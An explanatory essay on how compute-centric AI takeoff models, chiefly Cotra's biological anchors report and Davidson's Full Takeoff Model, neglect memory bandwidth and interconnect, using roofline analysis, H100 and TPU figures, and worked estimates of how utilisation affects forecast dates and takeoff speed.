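# How compute-centric AI takeoff models treat memory bandwidth and interconnect

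## What do compute-centric takeoff models count, and what do memory and networks add?

A compute-centric takeoff model is a simulation that forecasts how fast artificial intelligence will advance by tracking the computation that goes into it. Training a neural network means adjusting billions of numerical parameters, and most of that work is multiplying and adding. The models measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do each second (FLOP/s).

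An early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report (2020), which estimated when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Tom Davidson extended it in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, shifting the focus from when transformative AI would arrive to how fast takeoff would be. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combined a similar account of AI development with a model of the whole economy.

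Real systems must also move data. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and interconnect means the links between chips, servers and data centres. These models include neither in the quantities they multiply together.

### Effective compute

The case for counting FLOP is largely empirical. Epoch AI cites scaling-law research, which found that simple functions of computation predict neural network performance very well. Computation is also easier to measure than the quality of data or algorithms.

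Algorithms do improve, however, and a newer one may reach the same performance with less arithmetic. The models handle this with an exchange rate. Effective compute is physical FLOP multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms, so that, in Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. Studies that Epoch AI cites put the rate of improvement at a halving of the required FLOP every 9 to 16 months. A forecast of the largest training run is then a product:

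effective compute = dollars spent on computation × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

These models measure hardware progress in FLOP per dollar (FLOP/$), the amount of arithmetic that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI calculates this for the H100, an Nvidia chip that many AI developers have used for training. At about $30,000 and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the chip performs roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. This calculation assumes that the chip runs at peak speed all year.

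The last step converts effective compute into ability. Davidson's best guess is that a training run of 10³² effective FLOP, with 2020 algorithms as the baseline, would produce AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ would produce AI able to do all of them. The difference between these figures, four orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten), is the effective FLOP gap. Davidson considers a gap of one to eight OOMs plausible.

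### Takeoff speed and the date of arrival

Davidson defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. The definition concerns what AI could do, and companies might be much slower to use it. It also requires that developers have trained a model that can do the tasks, and that the world has enough runtime compute (computation for running trained models, also called inference) to run enough copies to replace the people now doing them.

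Takeoff time is the size of the gap divided by the speed of crossing it. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute in the largest training run grows by about half an OOM a year, so a gap of four OOMs takes about eight years to cross. In his full simulation, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms along the way, and the median takeoff across many runs with varied assumptions is about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the process to skiing down Mount Everest, because it is continuous but very fast.

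The models forecast the arrival date of advanced AI separately from takeoff speed, and a change that lengthens takeoff can bring that date forward. If full automation still requires 10³⁶ effective FLOP but the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them widens from four orders of magnitude to six, the requirement for 20% automation falls from 10³² to 10³⁰. Developers reach that level sooner, so AI starts helping with research sooner and full automation comes earlier than it otherwise would, even though takeoff lasts longer. An error in one of these models can therefore distort the forecast date but not the takeoff speed, or the reverse, so any claim about bandwidth has to specify which forecast it affects.

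### The path of data

*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides a computer into logic, memory and interconnect. The logic does the operations, and it stalls if the interconnect delivers data too slowly. In an AI chip, data takes several hops to reach the logic.

Data usually starts in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. It moves to a much smaller and faster memory on the processor itself, and then to the chip's arithmetic units, which specialise in multiplying matrices. Large matrices do not fit in the on-chip memory, so the chip works through them in tiles and fetches some of the data more than once. HBM's capacity limits the size of model that one chip can hold, and its bandwidth limits how fast the chip can refill its on-chip memory.

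Many models are too large for a single chip, so developers split the work, and partial results have to cross links between chips in the same server. The speed of these links limits how finely engineers can divide one calculation. A slower network joins the servers and limits how many of them can usefully work on one job. Links between data centres are usually slower still and affect the size of the largest possible training run. Gherghescu and Bădoiu (2024) studied the networking that very large runs would need and conclude that such training is technically possible but requires new methods of wide-area transport between sites.

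SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* gives the speed of three of these hops on the H100. The right-hand column shows the chip's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, divided by each speed.

| Hop | Bytes per second, per chip | Peak FLOP/s ÷ bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| HBM to processor | 3.35 × 10¹² | about 300 |
| Chip to chip within a server | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | about 2,200 |
| Server to server | 5 × 10¹⁰ | about 20,000 |

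The ratio in the right-hand column is the machine balance, the number of FLOP a job must do for each byte it moves to keep the arithmetic units busy. It rises by a factor of 67 from the first row to the last, so a job that keeps one chip fully occupied may leave most of that chip idle when the data has to come from another server.

### The roofline rule

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, gave the standard rule for turning these ratios into a speed:

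attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, FLOP done per byte moved × bytes per second)

The FLOP done per byte moved is a property of the job, which the literature calls its operational or arithmetic intensity. On a graph of attainable speed against intensity, the rule draws a slope that rises until it meets a flat line at peak speed, hence the name. A job under the flat part is compute-bound. A job under the slope is bandwidth-bound: data movement sets its speed and some arithmetic capacity sits idle. The corner where the lines meet is the machine balance. (Williams and colleagues avoided that term because earlier writers had used it for traffic between processor and cache, and they wanted to count traffic to main memory. Main memory is the sense here too.)

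A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3 × 10¹² bytes per second has a machine balance of about 333 FLOP per byte. If a job does 100 FLOP for each byte, the memory can supply data for 100 × 3 × 10¹² = 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the job reaches 30% of peak.

Suppose the job consists of 10¹⁸ FLOP. The arithmetic alone would take 1,000 seconds, but the chip must also move 10¹⁶ bytes, which takes 3,333 seconds. If the two overlap perfectly, the job takes 3,333 seconds. If they don't overlap at all, it takes 4,333 seconds and the chip averages 23% of peak. Doubling the peak FLOP/s wouldn't speed up the overlapped job, which would then reach 15% of the higher peak, but doubling the bandwidth would halve its time. With perfect overlap, a job that did 1,000 FLOP per byte would run twice as fast on a chip with double the peak FLOP/s and gain nothing from more bandwidth.

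Williams and colleagues describe a real example of this. AMD's Opteron X4 processor had slightly more than four times the peak speed of its predecessor, the X2, but it used the same socket and so the same memory channels. The corner of the roofline moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. Programs that did one FLOP per byte or fewer ran into the same memory limit as before.

### What sets the FLOP per byte

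For neural networks, whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic is the limit depends heavily on how many pieces of data the chip processes together. *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) shows this for matrix multiplication. Suppose a chip multiplies a batch of B tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), each a list of D numbers, by a D × F matrix of the model's parameters. That takes about 2BDF FLOP. At two bytes per number, the chip loads 2DF bytes of parameters and 2BD bytes of input, and writes 2BF bytes of output. When B is small compared with D and F, most of this traffic is parameters, which the chip loads once and reuses for every token, so the ratio of FLOP to bytes is about B. A chip with a machine balance of 300 FLOP per byte therefore needs about 300 tokens per batch before its arithmetic becomes the limit.

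Training usually exceeds this threshold easily. In an example from Austin and colleagues, each chip handles about 16,000 tokens at a time. With matrices 8,000 numbers wide, their formula gives about 3,200 FLOP per byte, ten times what an H100 requires.

Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, show that models needing similar FLOP can have very different runtimes when the chip does little arithmetic on each byte it reads. They ran GPT-2 and BERT-Base, which have nearly the same configuration, on an Intel processor, one input at a time. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, whereas GPT-2 generates one token after another and rereads its parameters for each. GPT-2 made orders of magnitude more memory accesses and took far longer, though a forecaster counting only FLOP would have rated the two about equal. Running one input at a time is an extreme case, since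 operators who serve many users can group requests into batches, and Gholami and colleagues note that large batches let the chip do more arithmetic per byte.

Links between chips follow the same rule with a different threshold. Austin and colleagues split one matrix multiplication across two of Google's AI chips (TPUs), each with a peak of 1.97 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a link of 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bytes per second. Each chip does half the arithmetic and sends its partial sums to the other. This takes D/2 FLOP per byte sent, where D is the width of the matrices, so D must be at least 8,755 to keep the chips busy. A larger batch solved the memory problem but does not help here, because the arithmetic and the traffic grow in proportion.

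### Utilisation and the price of FLOP

Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. The roofline rule gives an upper bound on it, which real programs often fall below. Austin and colleagues put the usable peak of Nvidia's H100 and B200 at around 80–85% of the advertised figure and that of TPUs at nearer 95%. Large groups of chips lose more to communication and imperfect division of the work, so ten chips of 10¹³ FLOP/s each deliver less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s together, as *Transformative AI and Compute* points out. The series recommends basing trends on the speed that hardware achieves on real workloads rather than its peak speed.

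The choice matters because a chip designer can trade bandwidth for FLOP. Google's TPU v6e has a peak of 9.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to that of the H100, but only 1.6 × 10¹² bytes per second of memory bandwidth, about half as much as the H100. On the job that does 100 FLOP per byte, the H100 can reach 34% of its peak and the TPU v6e 18%. Sail Research, in a company post about running models on the TPU v6e, cites estimates that HBM accounts for more than 63% of the cost of producing an AI accelerator. By using less of it, Google made a chip with excellent FLOP per dollar, but the chip's small memory and slow links make that value hard to realise even with fairly small models. Nvidia's H200, by contrast, has the same peak as the H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth. It can run a bandwidth-bound job up to 43% faster, but an index of FLOP/$ would not reflect that gain.

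### When FLOP alone will do

Memory and networks change how many FLOP a dollar of hardware performs, but not how many FLOP a given training run takes. A forecaster could account for this by including utilisation as a fourth factor in the product that gives effective compute. Because the growth rates of multiplied quantities add, the growth rate of effective compute would then be the sum of the growth rates of spending, peak FLOP/$, algorithmic efficiency and utilisation.

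Low utilisation doesn't affect takeoff speed if it stays constant. If chips always run at 30% of peak, a forecaster who assumes 100% overstates effective compute by about half an OOM. At half an OOM of growth a year, the forecast date is off by about one year, but the forecast time between 20% and full automation is unaffected. Falling utilisation is more serious because it reduces growth in effective compute every year. When workloads are bandwidth-bound, peak FLOP/s drops out of the roofline formula, and progress depends on how fast bandwidth per dollar improves and how much arithmetic engineers can get from each byte.

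A forecast can count FLOP alone if the work stays compute-bound at every hop, from HBM to the links between data centres. Otherwise, bandwidth per dollar and FLOP per byte must together grow as fast as peak FLOP per dollar throughout the takeoff.

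## How does the biological anchors model treat bandwidth and networking?

Cotra's 2020 report has no variable for memory bandwidth or interconnect. Data movement affects its forecast only through a fixed utilisation rate of about one third and as one of the factors behind its forecast of hardware prices.

### The requirement and the budget

Cotra asked what year a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the FLOP needed to train such a model using 2020 algorithms to the FLOP a developer could buy in each later year.

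Nobody knows how much computation such a model needs. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. She chose six possible answers, called the biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
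|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with more training data | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with more data still | 10³⁷ | 20% |
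| Genome | As powerful as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The horizon is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra let it range from one second of experience to about 30 years and called it her largest source of uncertainty. She gave the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

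The budget is spending × FLOP/$ × algorithmic efficiency, as in the previous section. Cotra assumes that from 2025 spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. FLOP/$ doubles every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the FLOP requirement every two to three years. If that halving takes 2.5 years, the budget grows by about 0.39 OOMs a year (0.15 from spending and 0.12 each from FLOP/$ and algorithms), and growth slows as each factor nears its ceiling. Comparing this budget with the anchors gives a probability of about 47% that transformative AI is affordable before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

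### One third of peak

Cotra assumes that a training run achieves about a third of its hardware's peak FLOP/s. On this assumption, an H100 that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at peak would perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁷. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* attributes the usual shortfall to the gap between processor and memory speeds. Cotra's single fraction covers all data movement, from HBM to the network between servers.

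Because the fraction is constant, it delays the forecast date without slowing the growth of the budget. The delay is about 1.2 years if the budget grows by 0.39 OOMs a year, and about two years once spending reaches its ceiling and only hardware and algorithms are still improving quickly. Both delays are small compared with the range of the requirement, which spans more than 20 OOMs according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*.

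Cotra applies the same one-third fraction to small and enormous training runs, but it might not stay constant. When she wrote, the most expensive published training run was that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, at roughly $1 million. Her spending ceiling of 1% of US GDP was about $200 billion in 2020, which allows spending to grow about 200,000-fold. Much of that money would have to buy more chips rather than better ones. Runs on more chips send more of their data over the slow links between servers, where a job must do about 20,000 FLOP per byte sent to keep an H100 busy.

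Even so, a moderate decline would change her dates only slightly. If utilisation fell from a third to a tenth over 20 years, the loss would be about half an OOM, and the budget would grow by about 0.365 OOMs a year instead of 0.39. After 20 years, the budget would be a little over a year behind her forecast.

### Interconnect as a source of growth

Cotra forecasts that FLOP per dollar will double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100 after six orders of magnitude of progress, half as many as the world achieved between the 1960s and the 2020s. In an appendix, she breaks down where the gains of the next 20 years or so might come from into factors that multiply together. Heim lists these factors.

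| Source of gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 | 0.48 |
| Chip design for deep learning, including low precision and relief of the communication bottleneck | 6 | 0.78 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over longer product cycles | 2 | 0.30 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over more years | 2 | 0.30 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and optimisation | 2 | 0.30 |
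| Total | 144 | 2.16 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the headline rate, which would give a 256-fold gain. It also covers little more than a third of the six orders of magnitude. The rest has to come later, from sources not on the list.

The last three factors make chips cheaper without making them faster. If designs improve more slowly, a chipmaker can recover its research costs over more years and a buyer can use a chip for longer before it becomes obsolete. These savings apply to the whole accelerator, including its memory and links, so bandwidth-bound jobs benefit as much as compute-bound ones.

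The biological anchors model includes bandwidth in its factor of six for chip design. Heim's summary does not split this factor between low precision and better communication, and the two overlap. Low precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 lets a chip do more arithmetic and halves the bytes it has to move, so it helps whether arithmetic or data movement is the limit. Better communication reduces the time that arithmetic units spend waiting. If utilisation starts at a third, removing all of that waiting could at most triple the useful work a chip does, so at least a factor of two would have to come from low precision and other design choices.

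Cotra holds utilisation constant, although a chip that spends less time waiting for data has higher utilisation. Her two assumptions are consistent if FLOP/$ means the FLOP that a dollar buys in practice. The one-third utilisation then sets the starting level, and later improvements in communication count as growth in FLOP/$. A forecaster who applied the growth rate to peak FLOP/s and then multiplied by a third again would be misusing the estimate.

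On either reading, Cotra includes a gain from better communication but no corresponding loss if memory and links fall behind arithmetic. The size of the omission depends on how far they lag. If the whole factor of six fails to materialise, the 20-year gain falls from 144-fold to 24-fold, FLOP/$ doubles every 4.4 years, and the budget ends up about two years behind schedule. In the extreme case, training is bandwidth-bound and neither the bandwidth of a chip nor the precision of its numbers improves at all. Extra transistors would then go unused as well, and only the eightfold gain from cheaper chips would remain. This reduces the budget by about 1.3 OOMs, a delay of three to four years.

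Delays of this size would not overturn a forecast whose median is around 2050, though they are comparable to the differences that people argue about in debates over AI timelines. They also depend on hardware estimates that Cotra called "unusually unstable" in the passage Heim quotes, where she expected that a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she would be very excited to see someone work out where, when and why hardware progress will run out.

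That uncertainty about whether networks will keep up does not widen the model's spread of dates, because the one-third is a single value and not a distribution. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra also entered the halving time of compute prices as a single value, which made the model overconfident. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes this objection with approval, although it also finds that her forecasts of price and spending were fairly close and that the large error was in algorithmic progress.

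### A brain measured in FLOP/s

Data movement is also missing from the model's estimate of how much compute is required. The lifetime, neural network and genome anchors, which together carry 80% of the weight, all depend on how much arithmetic a human brain does. For this, Cotra relied on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on how much computing power would match the brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. One of his methods multiplies the estimated number of signals crossing the brain's synapses each second by the FLOP needed to model the effect of each.

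The forecast is sensitive to the brain estimate. Making that estimate ten times higher raises the lifetime and genome anchors about tenfold. It raises the neural network anchors by more, because Cotra assumes that a network that does more arithmetic per second of experience also has more parameters, and therefore needs more training data.

Carlsmith also briefly described a "communication method". A researcher would estimate how much information the brain's neurons send each other per second, find computers that can move information at a similar rate, and use the computing power of those machines as evidence about the brain's.

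One candidate unit for the comparison is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow links in a very large network of data. Heim describes it as a response to the shortcomings of measuring arithmetic alone, and the Graph500 ranking uses it to compare supercomputers. Following a link is a reasonable analogue of a signal passing between neurons, and a supercomputer that can do a lot of arithmetic but has a poor interconnect scores badly on TEPS.

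As a made-up example, suppose that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and moves 10¹⁴ bytes per second. One H100 roughly matches the arithmetic, but its HBM supplies only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second, so matching the traffic would take about 30 H100s. If a transformative model had to move data at the brain's rate, each second of its training experience would cost about 30 times as much as a FLOP count implies, and at 0.39 OOMs a year the forecast date would be almost four years later.

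An estimate of the brain's internal traffic would be weak evidence about how much data a trained model must move. The brain's traffic reflects its evolved wiring, with slow cells and a great many connections, and an artificial network could do the same tasks without sending the same messages. Engineers also choose algorithms that do a lot of arithmetic per byte moved because those run well on their chips. But the same doubt applies to the FLOP/s estimate, which also describes a brain and not a program written for a GPU. Cotra accepts the analogy for arithmetic, and there is no obvious reason why it should hold there and fail completely for communication.

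Cotra's anchors have implications for how much data a model must move, though she doesn't use them. The neural network anchors have a ratio of parameters to arithmetic similar to that of existing networks, so the amount of parameter data per FLOP should be similar too. The genome anchor implies far less parameter data per FLOP. The human genome holds less than 10⁹ bytes, so a model with one parameter per byte would take up a small part of an H100's memory while doing as much arithmetic as the other brain-sized models. Reading its parameters would rarely limit its speed, although it would still have to move its intermediate results. A forecaster who wanted to include bandwidth could give each anchor its own utilisation, instead of using one third for all of them as Cotra does.

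### The processing overhang

Heim made the most direct criticism of FLOP/$ as a measure of hardware progress in the appendix to his 2021 series, where he calls its neglect of communication "a big deal". His example is Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100. It doubled the V100's performance on the matrix arithmetic used in AI, its memory bandwidth, and the speed of its links to other chips, but raised ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit performance only marginally. An index based on 32-bit FLOP/s would have shown very little progress, even though the chip was much better for AI.

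Heim concludes that AI hardware has a processing overhang, meaning arithmetic capacity that already exists but can't be used yet because memory and links can't supply it with data fast enough. Heim thinks an advance in interconnect could make a lot of this capacity usable at once.

A defender of Cotra can reply that her model already accounts for idle capacity, because it assumes chips achieve only a third of their peak performance. Heim himself recommends adjusting peak performance by a utilisation rate, as she did, and he calls her treatment of compute an excellent method overall.

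The reply is adequate for the level of FLOP/$ in a given year. It also implies a limit on the overhang, since if chips achieve a third of their peak, perfect memory and links could improve performance by at most a factor of three, and only once. In Cotra's model, that gain brings the date forward by about 1.2 years, though a sudden gain in the middle of a takeoff could matter more. But one fixed fraction cannot show whether the overhang is growing or shrinking, so the reply fails for the trend in FLOP/$. Heim asked forecasters to watch memory bandwidth more closely for this reason.

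Utilisation figures also cover only the jobs that people choose to run. Engineers avoid model designs that would leave most of a chip idle, so a measured utilisation of one third may leave out designs that nobody attempts because they would run at 5%. Better links would make some of these designs practical, and that gain would not show up as higher utilisation on existing jobs.

Heim proposed measuring hardware by the time it takes to finish a standard task, such as training a particular model to a set level of accuracy. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes such results, and combining them with prices would give a measure that includes the effects of memory, networks and software. This measure would have suited Cotra's purpose better than peak FLOP/$, but the results went back only to 2017, a very short record for forecasting prices to 2100.

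## How does Davidson's takeoff model treat bandwidth and networking?

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) makes the growth rates of hardware and algorithms depend on research funding and on how much of the research AI can do, whereas Cotra fixed them in advance. Its simulation, the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), has no variable for memory bandwidth or interconnect. Bandwidth could still matter in four places: the trend in FLOP/$, the share of the world's chips that one training run uses, runtime compute, and the compute that researchers use for software experiments. In all four, the FTM counts FLOP without deducting the time chips spend waiting for data.

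### Growth rates that add

At every time step, the FTM recalculates effective compute in the largest training run as the product of software (Davidson's word for algorithmic efficiency), FLOP/$ and dollars spent on FLOP. The growth rates of these factors, written g, therefore add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP/$) + g(dollars spent on FLOP)

Davidson splits the last factor again, into the dollars the world spends on FLOP and the share of the world's FLOP that goes into the largest run. He expects investment to speed up after "wake-up", when governments and companies grasp how much advanced AI is worth. His best guess is that this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The table gives his estimates for the years just after wake-up, excluding any help from AI. The rates are continuous, so 69% a year doubles a quantity annually and 230% multiplies it by ten.

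| Factor | Growth rate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's FLOP in the largest run | about 75% | 0.33 |
| Dollars spent on FLOP worldwide | about 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP/$ | about 25% at first | 0.11 |
| Software | about 31% | 0.13 |
| Total | about 153% | about 0.7 |

The share has to stop rising eventually, and growth then falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. Growth averages about 0.5 OOMs a year over a gap of four OOMs, so crossing the gap takes eight years, as in Davidson's simplest calculation. The first row of the table is even rougher than the rest, because he also describes the share as tripling every year, which would be a rate of 110%.

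### From eight years to three

The eight-year figure leaves out AI's own contribution. The FTM adds it through three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the inputs to each function are capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term.

The functions have a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Here, that means plenty of work on some tasks only partly makes up for a shortage on others. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the remaining human tasks limit how much this raises output. Davidson's best guess is that automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output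 by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³, which is between two and eight when x is one half. He applies the same logic to research.

In Davidson's model, a larger training run produces AI that can do more tasks, which speeds up both economic growth and research. The next run then has more money, cheaper FLOP and better software.

With human investment alone, the full simulation takes about 12 years to cross the gap, longer than in the simple calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation cuts this to about five years at Davidson's best-guess values. He and Epoch AI then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th of 12.5. The median is shorter than five years partly because they redrew any set of parameters which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This reduced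 the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. They also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 3.6 years, perhaps because Epoch AI was still developing the model.

### From research spending to better chips

The FTM uses a standard rule from growth economics in which FLOP/$ doubles r times each time cumulative research spending doubles. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP/$ by the growth rate of cumulative spending.

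| Period | r | Growth of FLOP/$ | Growth of cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

He uses the last row, so each doubling of cumulative research yields about five doublings of FLOP/$. He also lets r shrink towards zero as FLOP/$ approaches physical limits.

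Spending on hardware research was about $80 billion in 2022 and growing at about 4–5% a year. Davidson guesses that it will grow at 17% a year after wake-up, similar to US defence research between 1950 and 1962 (15%) and Nvidia's research budget between 2016 and 2021 (19%). If cumulative spending also grew at 17%, FLOP/$ would grow at 88% a year and double about every nine months. But decades of past spending make up most of the cumulative total, so its growth rate rises slowly and passes 10% only after about eight years.

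AI avoids this delay by doing some of the research. Its contribution multiplies the human one, so if people double the effort and AI doubles it again, the total rises fourfold. Laboratories and machinery still limit the pace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would make hardware research progress about 100 times faster.

The FTM's best guess for the delay between a better chip design and its commercial release is one year, with a range from no delay, for designs that existing factories can print, to 2.5 years, for designs that need a new factory. After release, new chips still take time to make up much of the world's stock, which the FTM tracks separately from annual production.

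The result is slow progress followed by very fast progress. In the median simulation, FLOP/$ has a doubling time of 3.1 years a decade before AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The doubling time falls to 2.7 years five years before that point, 1.2 years two years before, and 0.3 years one year before.

### Bandwidth and the FLOP/$ trend

The main text of Davidson's summary does not mention memory, bandwidth or the links between chips. His list of the framework's limitations includes the supply of training data, delays in deploying AI and the possibility of sudden jumps in ability, but not data movement. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, he takes an "outside view" of hardware, extrapolating from the historical relationship between spending and FLOP/$. A detailed study of current chips was beyond the report's scope, and he thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that such a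 study would lower his forecast.

Davidson counts spending on memory research but not the improvements in memory that result. His $80 billion figure covers the whole semiconductor industry, which makes memory chips as well as processors. When research produces a chip with more bandwidth but the same peak FLOP/s, as with Nvidia's H200, his measure of progress doesn't change, so his estimate of r is too low.

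An error in the other direction is possible if utilisation has been falling. The long-run figures come from Cotra's report, which converts FLOP/s into FLOP at a constant rate, so they cannot reflect changes in the share of time chips spend doing useful work. Constant utilisation, even if low, would leave r unchanged.

If utilisation had instead fallen by a hypothetical 5% a year between 2006 and 2022, it would have more than halved over the period. Usable FLOP/$ would have grown at 23% a year instead of 28%, and r would be 4.3 instead of 5.2. With cumulative spending growing at 17%, usable FLOP/$ would then grow at about 72% a year instead of 88%. Davidson also found an r of 4.3 for 2008–2018 on the ordinary data, so even a large historical decline in utilisation would leave r within the range of his estimates.

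The larger uncertainty is whether bandwidth per dollar would keep pace with FLOP/$ in the future. In the simulation's last year before full automation, FLOP/$ doubles in under four months, and a bandwidth-bound job would benefit fully only if bandwidth per dollar doubled as quickly. The historical r is little evidence either way, because memory and links rely partly on different technologies from arithmetic units, and AI researchers might improve one much faster than the other. A modeller could estimate a separate r for bandwidth per dollar by the same method, then let either FLOP/$ or bandwidth per dollar, whichever grew more slowly, limit bandwidth-bound work. Davidson does make r decline, which slows hardware progress late in the simulation, but the decline depends on how close FLOP/$ is to its own limit, and memory could fall behind well before FLOP/$ nears that limit.

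### The share of chips in one training run

Dedicating more of the world's chips to the largest training run adds about 0.33 orders of magnitude a year to its compute at first, three times as much as better FLOP/$. It also depends more on interconnect than better FLOP/$ does, since a run on more chips spreads its work over more servers.

Davidson's estimate of how far the share can rise starts from work by Drew Lohn, a researcher at CSET. Lohn estimated that the world's discrete GPUs (those sold as separate processors) could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year if they ran non-stop at perfect utilisation. Including the processors in phones and other devices raised the figure to about 2 × 10²⁹. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson takes 10% of the total as a realistic maximum for one run, which could mean using 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest published run in mid-2022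 used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three to four OOMs below that maximum. He expected this gap to shrink to one or two OOMs by 2030, as spending on large runs outpaced the growth of the world's stock.

These calculations count every FLOP equally, however slow the connections between chips. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as many chips and the extra traffic between them cuts utilisation from 30% to 10%. The run performs about 33 times as many FLOP, a gain of 1.5 OOMs, but the FTM would count 100 times as many, a gain of two OOMs.

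Davidson allows for networking when he guesses how quickly the share will rise. It grew at about 150% a year between 2012 and 2018, and he expects slower growth because engineering barriers, such as building the infrastructure to distribute training efficiently over many chips, will be much greater. He calls his figure of one OOM every two years a wild guess and can imagine anything from two OOMs in one year to one OOM in four years. This range reflects the difficulty of networking but affects only how fast the share rises. In the FTM, once a run has its chips, they work as well together as they would apart.

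The omission matters most for very short takeoffs. In his forum post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that devoting a larger fraction of the world's chips to training plays a central role in takeoffs of less than a year. In one scenario in the full report, a single company buys most of a chipmaker's output for a year and trains a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If the effective FLOP gap were only two OOMs, this training run would close it in one step, provided engineers could make such a large cluster work as one machine.

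A slower takeoff depends less on the share. If the gap is four OOMs and the share can grow by one, the other factors have to cover the remaining three. Even if the share couldn't grow, the simple calculation would give ten years instead of eight.

### Running the models

Takeoff also requires enough runtime compute to replace human workers, but Davidson finds that this "is rarely a bottleneck to automation". His best guess is that running one copy of a model able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 2020 algorithms. He calculates that by the time a developer can afford the 10³⁶ effective FLOP needed to train that model, the world could run about ten trillion copies.

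A rough calculation gives a similar number. If the training run uses 10% of the world's FLOP for a year, the world can perform 10³⁷ effective FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10²⁹ each second. Dividing by 10¹⁶ effective FLOP per second for each copy gives 30 trillion copies.

This surplus would remain large even under a severe bandwidth penalty. If trained models achieved only 3% of peak because chips spent most of their time rereading parameters, ten trillion copies would become 300 billion, still more than 30 for every person alive. The conclusion is weaker if powerful AI is easy to train. Davidson also ran his simulations with a median training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, and if each copy still needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the world could run only about 100 million copies. At 3% of peak that would be three million, far too few to replace the world's workers. A model that needs less compute to train would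 probably also need less to run, so the actual shortage would probably be milder. Davidson notes that runtime compute can run short when the training requirement is low.

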